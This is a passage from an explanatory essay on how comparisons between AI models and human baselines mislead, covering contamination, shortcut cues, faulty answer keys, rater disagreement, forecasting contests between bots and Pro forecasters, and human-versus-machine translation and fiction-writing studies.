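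The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Observers ruled out a trick by the trainer, and a formal inquiry declared the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. A language model can also answer correctly for unintended reasons, such as having seen the answers in its training data.

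Even careful experiments can mislead. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. The researchers inferred that infants prefer helpful characters. Another group later noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both, the infants showed no preference. After more argument, a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for helpers. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely test a claim this thoroughly, partly because conferences reward novelty.

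Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the approach to a claim that GPT-3 could match people at reasoning by analogy. In one test, people and models had to change "pqrs" in the same way that "abc" changes to "abd". Mitchell and Lewis then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and several later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but evaluators can run the same check on new ones.

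Two test-takers can also get the same answer for different reasons, which a score based only on correct answers doesn't show. In another of Mitchell's studies, people and models solved simple visual puzzles and stated the rule they had used. When their solutions were right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences on a larger scale by giving 54 openly available language models text versions of 13 standard psychology tasks and comparing the results with published human data. In one task, the test-taker must respond to one colour and hold back for any other. People wrongly responded on 21.4% of the hold-back trials and the models on 25.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the models' average describes neither the nine largest models, which never made this mistake,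 nor the other 45, which must have averaged about 30%.

In another task, the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places back. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often when the letter had appeared recently in a different position. But the models also made this error on 32.8% of ordinary letters, against 7.1% for people. A researcher looking only for the shared effect would miss this difference and conclude that the models were behaving like people.

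CogBattery provides another example of hidden ability. Hou and colleagues tested whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.71, and the models' stated confidence scored 0.57. When Hou and colleagues instead used the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, the score rose to about 0.71, although they could calculate this for only 48 of the models. These probabilities contained information about which answers were right that the models' stated confidence didn't convey well.

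Hou and colleagues didn't test people on the text versions, so some of the differences between people and models may come from the test conditions. In the first round of a memory test, the models recalled 13.5 of 16 words and people recalled 7.2, but the word list stayed visible to the models throughout, while people had to remember it. The study also excluded closed commercial models, so it doesn't show how the strongest systems behave.

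### Participants who secretly use a model

Some participants in a baseline study may paste the questions into a chatbot. Suppose people would score *H* unaided, the model scores *M*, and a share *c* of the human answers really come from an equally good model. The measured human score is then (1 − *c*)*H* + *cM*, and the measured gap is

*M* − [(1 − *c*)*H* + *cM*] = (1 − *c*)(*M* − *H*).

The measured gap shrinks towards zero as more of the human answers come from the model, whichever side is ahead. If people score 70% and the model 90%, the true gap is 20 points. Evaluators would measure 19.8 points if 1% of the human answers came from the model, 18.4 points if 8% did, and 4 points if 80% did. At 80%, they might conclude that people and the model were nearly equal.

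The best evidence on how often participants use AI to complete online studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and took paid studies on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They matched the participants' ChatGPT histories with their 712,930 study submissions, so they could see when ChatGPT was used instead of guessing from the style of the answers. About 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years.

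AI use could still affect a benchmark more than that average suggests. The 1% covers more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, and a difficult knowledge test gives people more reason to seek help than an opinion survey does. About half of the affected submissions included AI help with questions of knowledge or reasoning. AI use was also more common in longer and better-paid studies, so paying people more to try hard may make cheating more tempting, though the data can't show whether pay was the cause. Just 21 of the 408 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, so one or two heavy users could badly distort a small baseline study. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, although three-quarters of the participants used other AI services too.

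Other estimates vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and suspected AI use by 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Some of the Mechanical Turk responses may have come from coordinated accounts, since about 41% of those participants had closely related internet addresses. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions to some studies by one laboratory. Fully automated responses seem rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that found likely machine-written text in under 1% of responses from 12 survey companies but in about 16% from a thirteenth.

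Researchers have tried several ways to prevent or detect AI use by participants, with mixed results. The simplest is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from 4 people in 50 to none, which could be chance. They also recorded when participants copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, which they recommend as a way to detect AI use. Blocking paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions.

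Odd personal questions can also help detect AI use. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine automated agents complete a survey and found that no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished the agents from people best, but they are little help when a benchmark asks only for a letter or a number. About half of the affected submissions in the Prolific data involved answers of that kind. Researchers collecting a small expert baseline can avoid much of the problem by supervising participants in person. For online studies, Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort.

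Strict checks risk excluding honest people. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) flagged 38% of the people who began the study because they had selected and copied text during screening. Some may have been using AI, but others may only have wanted to look up a word.

Removing suspicious answers after collecting them can distort the comparison. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compares the morals that people and models draw from stories. Its researchers discarded about 12% of the human answers because they were too similar to AI-written ones, then collected replacements. They acknowledge that this may have biased the sample towards people who don't think like a model. The filter could have removed an honest participant's answer, such as "be kind to strangers", because a model had written something similar. Losing such answers would make people and models look more different than they are.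 Evaluators who use such a filter should report the comparison both with and without the discarded answers.

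## Checking the questions and the answer key

Faulty questions or a faulty answer key can make a result misleading even when the evaluator has chosen the right people and tested them and the model under fair conditions. Four kinds of problem can change a score without any difference in ability.

| Problem | Usual effect on the comparison | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the test items or their answers were in the model's training data | Raises the model's score | Use new or private items |
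| Shortcuts: something irrelevant in an item gives away the answer | Raises the score of whoever picks up the clue, usually the model | Change the wording, or remove information that an honest answer needs |
| Wrong keys | Lowers the score of whoever is right | Have experts re-mark the items |
| Disagreement: competent people give different answers | Lowers the average person's score | Publish each person's answers |

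### Contamination and shortcuts

Suppose a model can solve 70% of the items in a test without having been trained on them, but a random 20% of the items were in its training data and it reproduces their answers correctly. It will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. If people score 74%, the model will appear to be 2 points ahead, though it would be 4 points behind if none of the items had been in its training data.

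Famous tests are especially likely to appear in a model's training data. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to study when children begin to understand other people's beliefs. In the story, Sally hides a marble and leaves, and Anne moves it. The child then says where Sally will look. The story and its answer are probably in the web text used to train models, so a model could answer correctly without working out what Sally believes.

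To check for contamination, evaluators can write new items and see whether the model's score falls. The score may fall only because the new items are harder, so people need to take both sets too. If the model's score drops from 76% to 70% while people's scores drop from 74% to 69%, harder items probably explain most of the change.

New items can also bring new mistakes. *VeRA* (2026) describes a way to generate new versions of known competition maths problems and compute each answer with a program. Experts checked 220 of the new problems and found no errors. But when the researchers generated harder versions, only 1,733 of 2,299 passed the first check, and repairs saved another 454. *JFinBench* (2026) draws its questions from the latest Japanese financial certification exams, so its makers can keep updating it. In early versions, human checkers found that the software had recorded conditions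 listed in a question as answer options and copied "continued on the next page" into the question text.

A shortcut can inflate a score even if the model has never seen the item. In the insurance company's letter-sorting test, every letter for the fraud team might carry the same scanner stamp. A model trained on similar letters could sort them by the stamp without understanding the text. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language-understanding tests, reports that both simple methods and the best systems of the time exploited such patterns in popular benchmarks. People seldom benefit from these patterns because they haven't studied thousands of labelled examples. The company could remove the stamps and test again. It could also delete the body of each letter. If the model still did much better than chance, something other than the body must be revealing the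 answer.

Some benchmark makers try to remove shortcuts by keeping only the items that an existing model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that this can also remove all the items that test a skill the model has already mastered. A newer model could then rank first by making different mistakes, without making fewer. The method also invalidates any comparison between people and the model used for filtering. Even if that model answered 80% of the original items correctly, it would score 0% on the remaining ones by construction.

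### How wrong keys can reverse a result

Besides SuperGLUE's uneven testing conditions, Declerck and colleagues found errors in its answer keys. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the keyed answer is "true". Anyone who understood the passage would lose the mark. (Human translations that evaluators use as a standard for marking machine translation can be faulty too.)

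Errors in the answer key can make the less accurate side score higher. For example, a test might have two possible answers per item and the wrong key for 8% of its items. People answer 95% of the items correctly, whether or not the key is right. A model answers 92% of the correctly keyed items correctly and matches the wrong key on half of the others. Because there are only two options, a person loses the mark for answering a wrongly keyed item correctly and gains it by making a mistake.

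| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from well-keyed items | 0.92 × 95% = 87.4% | 0.92 × 92% = 84.64% |
| Marks from wrongly keyed items | 0.08 × 5% = 0.4% | 0.08 × 50% = 4% |
| **Measured score** | **87.8%** | **88.6%** |
| Wrongly keyed items truly answered correctly | 0.08 × 95% = 7.6% | 0.08 × 50% = 4% |
| **True accuracy** (first row plus fourth) | **95%** | **88.6%** |

The model scores 6.4 points below people, but errors in the answer key make it appear 0.8 points ahead. The errors lower people's score by 7.2 points and leave the model's score unchanged, because the marks it wrongly gains and loses cancel out.

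The reversal happens because the model's answers match the wrong keys far more often than people's answers do. If the model had actually been right on 92% of every kind of item, it would have scored 85.3%, and people would still have been ahead, by 2.5 points instead of the true 3. In general, if a share *e* of the keys is wrong on a test with two answer choices, and neither the model's accuracy nor people's accuracy varies between items, the measured gap is 1 − 2*e* times the true one. Under those conditions, wrong keys shrink the gap but can't reverse it unless more than half of them are wrong.

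A model's answers might match wrong answers in the key because those were in its training data or because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key. Someone who answered every question correctly would score 92% on this test, so a higher score would be a warning sign.

### Audits of benchmarks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject for errors, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of these 5,700 questions were faulty. After adjusting for the sampling, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty.

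The faults included unclear questions, missing options and wrong answer keys. In some college chemistry questions, software had turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and roughly a third of the 100 had a wrong key, so a virologist who answered everything correctly would have scored no more than about 70%.

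Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues also emphasise changes in the models' ranking, which are less convincing. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first, but it was 16th on a leaderboard of more than 50 models, and it tied for first with three others in a group of ten. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and the percentages imply that the best of the ten models got 40 right and the worst 37. In another subject, human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could have caused that drop only if more than 80% of the questions were faulty, so something else about the two tests probably differed.

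In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answers. In some cases, the intended answer may also have been obvious even though the question was unclear. Many of the law questions, for example, are based on US law but don't specify it.

These MMLU results and the models tested are now outdated. Evaluators now compare the leading models on harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions across mathematics, science, engineering and the humanities. Harder questions are also more difficult to check. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used outside experts, several models and a final panel to review every question. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

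The 73% includes items with faults in the question and items that the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle, so it is not the share of HLE's keys that are incorrect. The reviewers attempted repairs only in fields where answers are relatively easy to verify, such as mathematics and physics. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. A human baseline marked against the old key would need re-marking before it could be compared with the new scores.

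Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used models' answers to help find suspicious items. Experts made the final decisions, but using models to choose which keys to check can introduce a bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models answer statistics questions, re-checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. In one high-school exam, it found that 2 of the 25 keys were wrong (8%, as in the example above). But this method couldn't have found a wrong key that most models agreed with.

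Correcting only the keys that differ from a model's answers can make a comparison less accurate. In the example, the model's answers differ from half of the wrong keys. If reviewers fix those and leave the rest, the model's score rises to 92.6% and people's to 91.4%, so the model's false lead grows from 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points.

A random sample avoids this bias, provided that the experts don't see the models' answers. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether misleading information causes models to make mistakes, reports an audit of 150 items sampled without regard to how models had answered. Two people independently judged each item and found one faulty. With a sample of that size, the true rate of faulty items could plausibly be as high as 3%. The auditors also came from the benchmark makers' research group and did not consult outside sources, so they may have missed some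 factual errors.

### Questions on which people disagree

Some questions have no single correct answer. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some regulators have said yes. Bowman and Dahl also cite a 2019 study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several benchmarks on whether one statement follows from another.

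Ying and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement using 30 items from each of ten benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social situations. They asked 240 people to rate the possible answers on a scale from 1 to 100, and checked which answer each person favoured. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the benchmark's answer. On 80 of the 300 items (26.7%), fewer than half did.

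In one item, participants had to say whether "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. Most thought it was, but the keyed answer is "unsupportive". In another, they were split over whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic. In a later version of the study, which covers nine of the benchmarks, agreement ranged from 45% on supportive language to 88% on simple ethical questions.

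The 63.5% figure doesn't mean that over a third of the keys are wrong. Participants may have been careless, or may have understood the task differently than the benchmark's makers did. The rating scale also forces a choice people may not have meant to make. On a yes-or-no item, a rating of 51 counts as "yes", even though the person is almost undecided. More than half of all ratings fell between 20 and 80.

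Disagreement among people can make a model look superhuman. Suppose that on every item of a test, 70% of people choose answer A and 30% choose B, and the key follows the majority. The average person scores 70%. A model that has learned to predict the majority's choice scores 100%, though it may understand the questions no better than anyone else. Bowman and Dahl point out that the tasks differ, because people give their own opinion while the model predicts the most common one.

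If researchers publish each person's answers, readers can see how much of a model's lead comes from disagreement among people. In this example, two randomly chosen people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while the model agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. The model is a good guide to the majority view, but no answer would satisfy everyone.

How to handle disputed items depends on the claim being tested. Bowman and Dahl want benchmark makers to remove mistakes and handle ambiguous items properly. Ying and colleagues want to keep items that divide people and test whether a model's answers are spread the same way as people's. A model that always chooses A would do badly on this test if 30% of people prefer another answer. This approach suits claims that a model thinks like people. It is of little use to a company that wants to know whether a model can calculate insurance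 payments correctly, which should instead rewrite any question on which its experts disagree.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests avoid the usual form of contamination. The answers, such as next month's petrol price, don't exist when the test takes place, so nobody can have memorised them.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest between people and bots, which are programs that use language models to research questions and estimate probabilities. The human team consists of ten "Pro" forecasters with excellent records on the site. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that they outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the Pros were better or prove that the teams were equal.

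Each team's score depends on the probability it gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If an event happens after the Pros gave it a 70% chance and the bots 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15.4. The last column below converts each season's average into the probability that would produce it if the Pros had given 70% to the correct outcome every time.

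| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The gap almost disappeared within about a year, and most of the change came before spring 2026. Better bots are the most likely explanation, but the questions differ each season, and easier questions would also narrow the gap because both teams would give high probabilities to the right outcomes. The improvement from spring to summer is small enough that it could be luck.

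The Pros looked stronger as individuals. In summer, four of them beat every bot. Team selection also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

Metaculus says that, to keep the comparison in its spring contest fair, it chose the ten bots by their results on 198 scored questions that the Pros didn't answer, then compared the teams on 99 others. Picking the bots that did best on those 99 would have rewarded luck. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

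The Pros and the bots still worked under different conditions. The Pros had three days to think about each question and could discuss it with one another. Each bot had to answer within the last hour and a half of that period, so it may have had more recent news.

The contest also had faulty questions and shortcuts. In spring, Metaculus cancelled 30 of the bots' 327 questions. On some questions about quantities, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, bots could gain points by putting all their probability on whole numbers. People could do this only by clicking carefully on a chart. The advantage had nothing to do with forecasting skill, so Metaculus changed the format of these questions when it found the problem.

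A model can also copy other people's forecasts. This is one objection to ForecastBench, a separate comparison of models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the top systems may just be combining prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. ForecastBench's human forecasts also date from 2024, so comparing them with newer models requires extrapolation. Metaculus, by contrast, has its Pros and bots answer the same questions at the same time.

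Even a well-run contest covers only questions that events will settle fairly soon. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes several kinds of forecast that such contests leave largely untested. One is the conditional forecast, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. That forecast can't be checked if they lose. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

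Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so even a correct conditional forecast wouldn't show whether their victory had harmed the economy. The institute is using a strategy game called Freeciv to study such questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, though forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the real world.

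Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual subjects either. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it later solved one.

A forecasting contest also cannot measure whether a model writes good claim summaries or letters of complaint, because no later event will show which of two versions is better.

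## Judging human and AI writing side by side

Suppose the insurance company uses a model to write letters explaining why it has refused a claim. Nobody can mark these letters against an answer key, because thousands of different letters would be acceptable. Someone has to read and judge the model's letter alongside one written by a staff member. The verdict can depend on who the reader is, how much of the text they see, how good the staff member's letter is, and whether they know which letter the model wrote.

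### Ratings, choices and marked errors

Judges can score each text separately, for example from 0 to 100. The scores show how much the texts differ, but one judge may give a 60 to a text that another would give an 80, so evaluators usually adjust for how generous each judge is.

In a pairwise comparison, a reader sees two texts for the same task and picks the better one or calls a tie. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) points out that judges agree with one another more when they rank texts than when they score them on a fixed scale. But a choice doesn't show how much better the winner is. If a model's letters beat staff-written letters in 70% of comparisons, they could be slightly better or much better.

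Judges can also mark every error and grade how serious it is. Other people can then check the marks, but the overall score depends on how much each kind of error counts. Suppose a staff member's letter has four minor errors and the model's has one major error. The staff member's letter scores better if a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, and worse if it counts three times as much.

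### The 2018 parity claim

Researchers have used all three methods for years to compare human and machine translation. In 2018, Hany Hassan and other Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. Bilingual crowdworkers saw one sentence and one translation at a time, and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The average scores for the system and the professionals did not differ significantly, which the researchers defined as parity. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two things are equal, as a later section explains. Their method was standard at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest between systems. They released their data so that others could check the claim.

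Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators, who had 13.7 years of experience on average, to compare the same human and machine translations in pairs. The raters did not know which translation came from a person. Four saw the Chinese original and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the translations and chose the better English. Each rater judged some single sentences and some whole articles. To catch careless raters, the researchers scrambled the words in a few translations and replaced one rater who did badly on these.

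| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On single sentences, the raters who judged meaning chose the machine's text 103 times and the human's 86 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On whole articles, they chose the human's text 104 times and the machine's 74 times, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

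Some translation mistakes are visible only in a longer text. In one six-sentence article, the professional always translated an app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while the system translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In another article, the system correctly translated the name "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence but wrote "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese original, has little reason to suspect an error. The system translated each sentence separately, while the professional could read the whole article, so judging isolated sentences hid an advantage of the human translation.

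The fluency results surprised the researchers because fluency was supposed to be this kind of system's main strength. One explanation they offer is that most raters who judged meaning were native Chinese speakers and may have been more forgiving of English that followed the Chinese closely.

The last row of the table also shows how the win-or-tie rate, a popular summary figure, can mislead. This rate is the share of comparisons in which judges find the model's text better than or equal to the human one. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks covered in a later section, uses it with expert judges. For the fluency of whole articles, raters preferred the human translation more than twice as often as the machine's, yet the machine's win-or-tie rate was 22.0% + 28.5% = 50.5%, which could be mistaken for an even match. The human translation's rate was 78.0%. Evaluators can avoid the confusion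 by reporting wins, ties and losses separately.

### Raters, source texts and human translators

In their 2020 reassessment, Läubli and colleagues reported these results alongside new tests of other choices in the original evaluation.

The choice of raters may affect how human and AI translations compare. In one study, two professional translators and three language-technology researchers, all three native Chinese speakers, ranked translations of 299 sentences. Both groups ranked the human translation first. On the study's scale, it led by 1.05 among the translators and by 0.38 among the researchers, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant. The translators also agreed with each other more than the researchers did. With so few raters, some of these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their training.

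The source texts also made a difference. Half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the 2018 test were originally written in English. Translators had put them into Chinese, and the system and the professionals were translating them back. Translators tend to simplify, so these sentences were easier for a machine to handle. The sentences originally written in Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary, and the human translation of them was significantly better. On the sentences that began in English, the machine had a small lead that could be due to chance.

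Läubli and colleagues also ordered a second human translation from another agency, which had a native English speaker revise it. Professional raters who compared the two human versions of whole articles preferred the first for accuracy by 64.0% to 27.0%. "Professional human translation" therefore covers a wide range of quality, and a parity claim needs to say whose work the machine matched. Against the machine, the second version had a lead for accuracy of 50.0% to 41.0% on whole articles, too small to rule out chance. (The researchers report no significant preference on single sentences either, but their figures of 46.6% to 34.6% over 416 judgements would normally count as one.)

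Error marking helped explain these preferences. One of the researchers, who is bilingual, checked 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them, and found at least one error in 81 sentences of the first human translation, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine translation. The second human translation had missing words in 69 sentences, more than the machine's 56, probably because the reviser cut content to make the English smoother. The machine got the word order wrong in 17 sentences, compared with one for the first translator, and used "his" for Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter.

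Läubli and colleagues recommend using professional translators as raters and having them judge whole documents, for fluency as well as accuracy. They also recommend using texts originally written in the source language and not revising the human translations so heavily that they lose meaning. Their evidence covers only news translated from Chinese to English. But after WMT adopted some of these changes in 2019, an English-to-Czech system that had beaten the human translation in 2018 did significantly worse than human translators.

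### Human translations since 2022

Newer systems have ranked above many of the human translations they compete with, even in well-designed tests. For some language pairs, WMT has annotators mark and grade every error, and it ranks the human translation alongside the systems. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the human translations' positions over three years.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human translation |
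|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two translations) |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two translations) |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
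| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

A human translation came first in five of the six contests in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, so a second-place translation may have been almost as good as the winner.

Kim and colleagues also report that annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of passages, depending on the human translation. These percentages are a poor guide to how a translation ranks. The 2022 English-to-Chinese and 2023 Chinese-to-English human translations both had errors in about 86% of passages, yet one ranked first and the other twelfth. Annotators who mark every small flaw in a human translation presumably do the same with the systems' translations.

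The 2025 contest covered more languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The main objections to the 2018 claim don't explain this result, because professional annotators judged the translations, the sources were whole documents originally in the source language, and the organisers deliberately chose difficult texts.

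It is still unclear how good the human translations are. Tom Kocmi, who helps to run the contest, told the translation industry site Slator that the human translators face fatigue and time pressure and are not allowed to work by correcting machine translations. He considers claims of human parity unreliable. The best systems now often outscore the translation that the organisers commissioned, but a specialist with more time might still do better than either.

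Leading systems also make mistakes that people easily avoid. The Last Translation Benchmark, by Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), collects 3,456 difficult inputs across 109 languages. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although the nurses must be men to hold that record. Contributors chose the examples because leading models fail on them, so the benchmark can't measure how often typical users meet such errors.

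### Expert and general readers of fiction

Readers can check a translation against the original, but with fiction they have only their own judgement, and groups of readers can reach opposite conclusions about the same passages.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them graduates or students of leading US master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and models got the same instructions, which contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the passage. The writers received $75 per passage and had no time limit.

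The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. They saw one human and one AI passage in random order, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose which of the two was closer to it in style. They could not call a tie, and they had to explain each choice in two or three sentences.

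The researchers then added a stronger AI condition for 30 of the living authors. For each author, they fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o, training the existing model further on the author's complete works, except for the passages on which they had based the writing task.

| | Instructions only: odds ratio | Chose AI | After fine-tuning: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
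| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI passages and one below 1 favours the human ones, but these figures look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, its odds of winning are 74/26, or 2.85, and the human passage's odds are 26/74, or 0.35. The odds ratio is one divided by the other, about 8.1. So a ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI passage nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. Chakrabarty and his co-authors give the percentages for the fine-tuned model. Those for the models that had only instructions come from running the same calculation backwards:

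share choosing AI = √OR / (1 + √OR),

where OR is the odds ratio. For example, √0.16 is 0.4, and 0.4/1.4 is 29%.

Before fine-tuning, trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers slightly preferred the AI ones for quality and were evenly split on style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The least certain result is the trained writers' preference on quality, where the true figure is plausibly between about 52% and 63%.

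*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning, while the table implies 73%. The two figures probably differ because the higher one counts majority votes, which tend to be more lopsided than individual choices. Three experts judged each of the 150 pairs of passages, and 82.7% corresponds to 124 pairs.

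The two sides also prepared differently for the comparison after fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published, while the writers had 20 samples and whatever they already knew. A writer who had studied all of the author's books for months might have done better too. The reversal also rests on only 30 AI passages, one per author, though readers preferred the AI for quality in 28 of the 30 cases. The passages were too short to test plot or character development. In a later *New York Times* quiz, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% also preferred the AI ones.

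### Why studies of creative writing conflict

The results of other comparisons of human and AI stories differ even more. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed five of them, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total. The table shows how often readers preferred the AI text in four of the five.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
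| Business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| Literary critics | Patricio Pron, an established novelist | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and professional writers | Authors of *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

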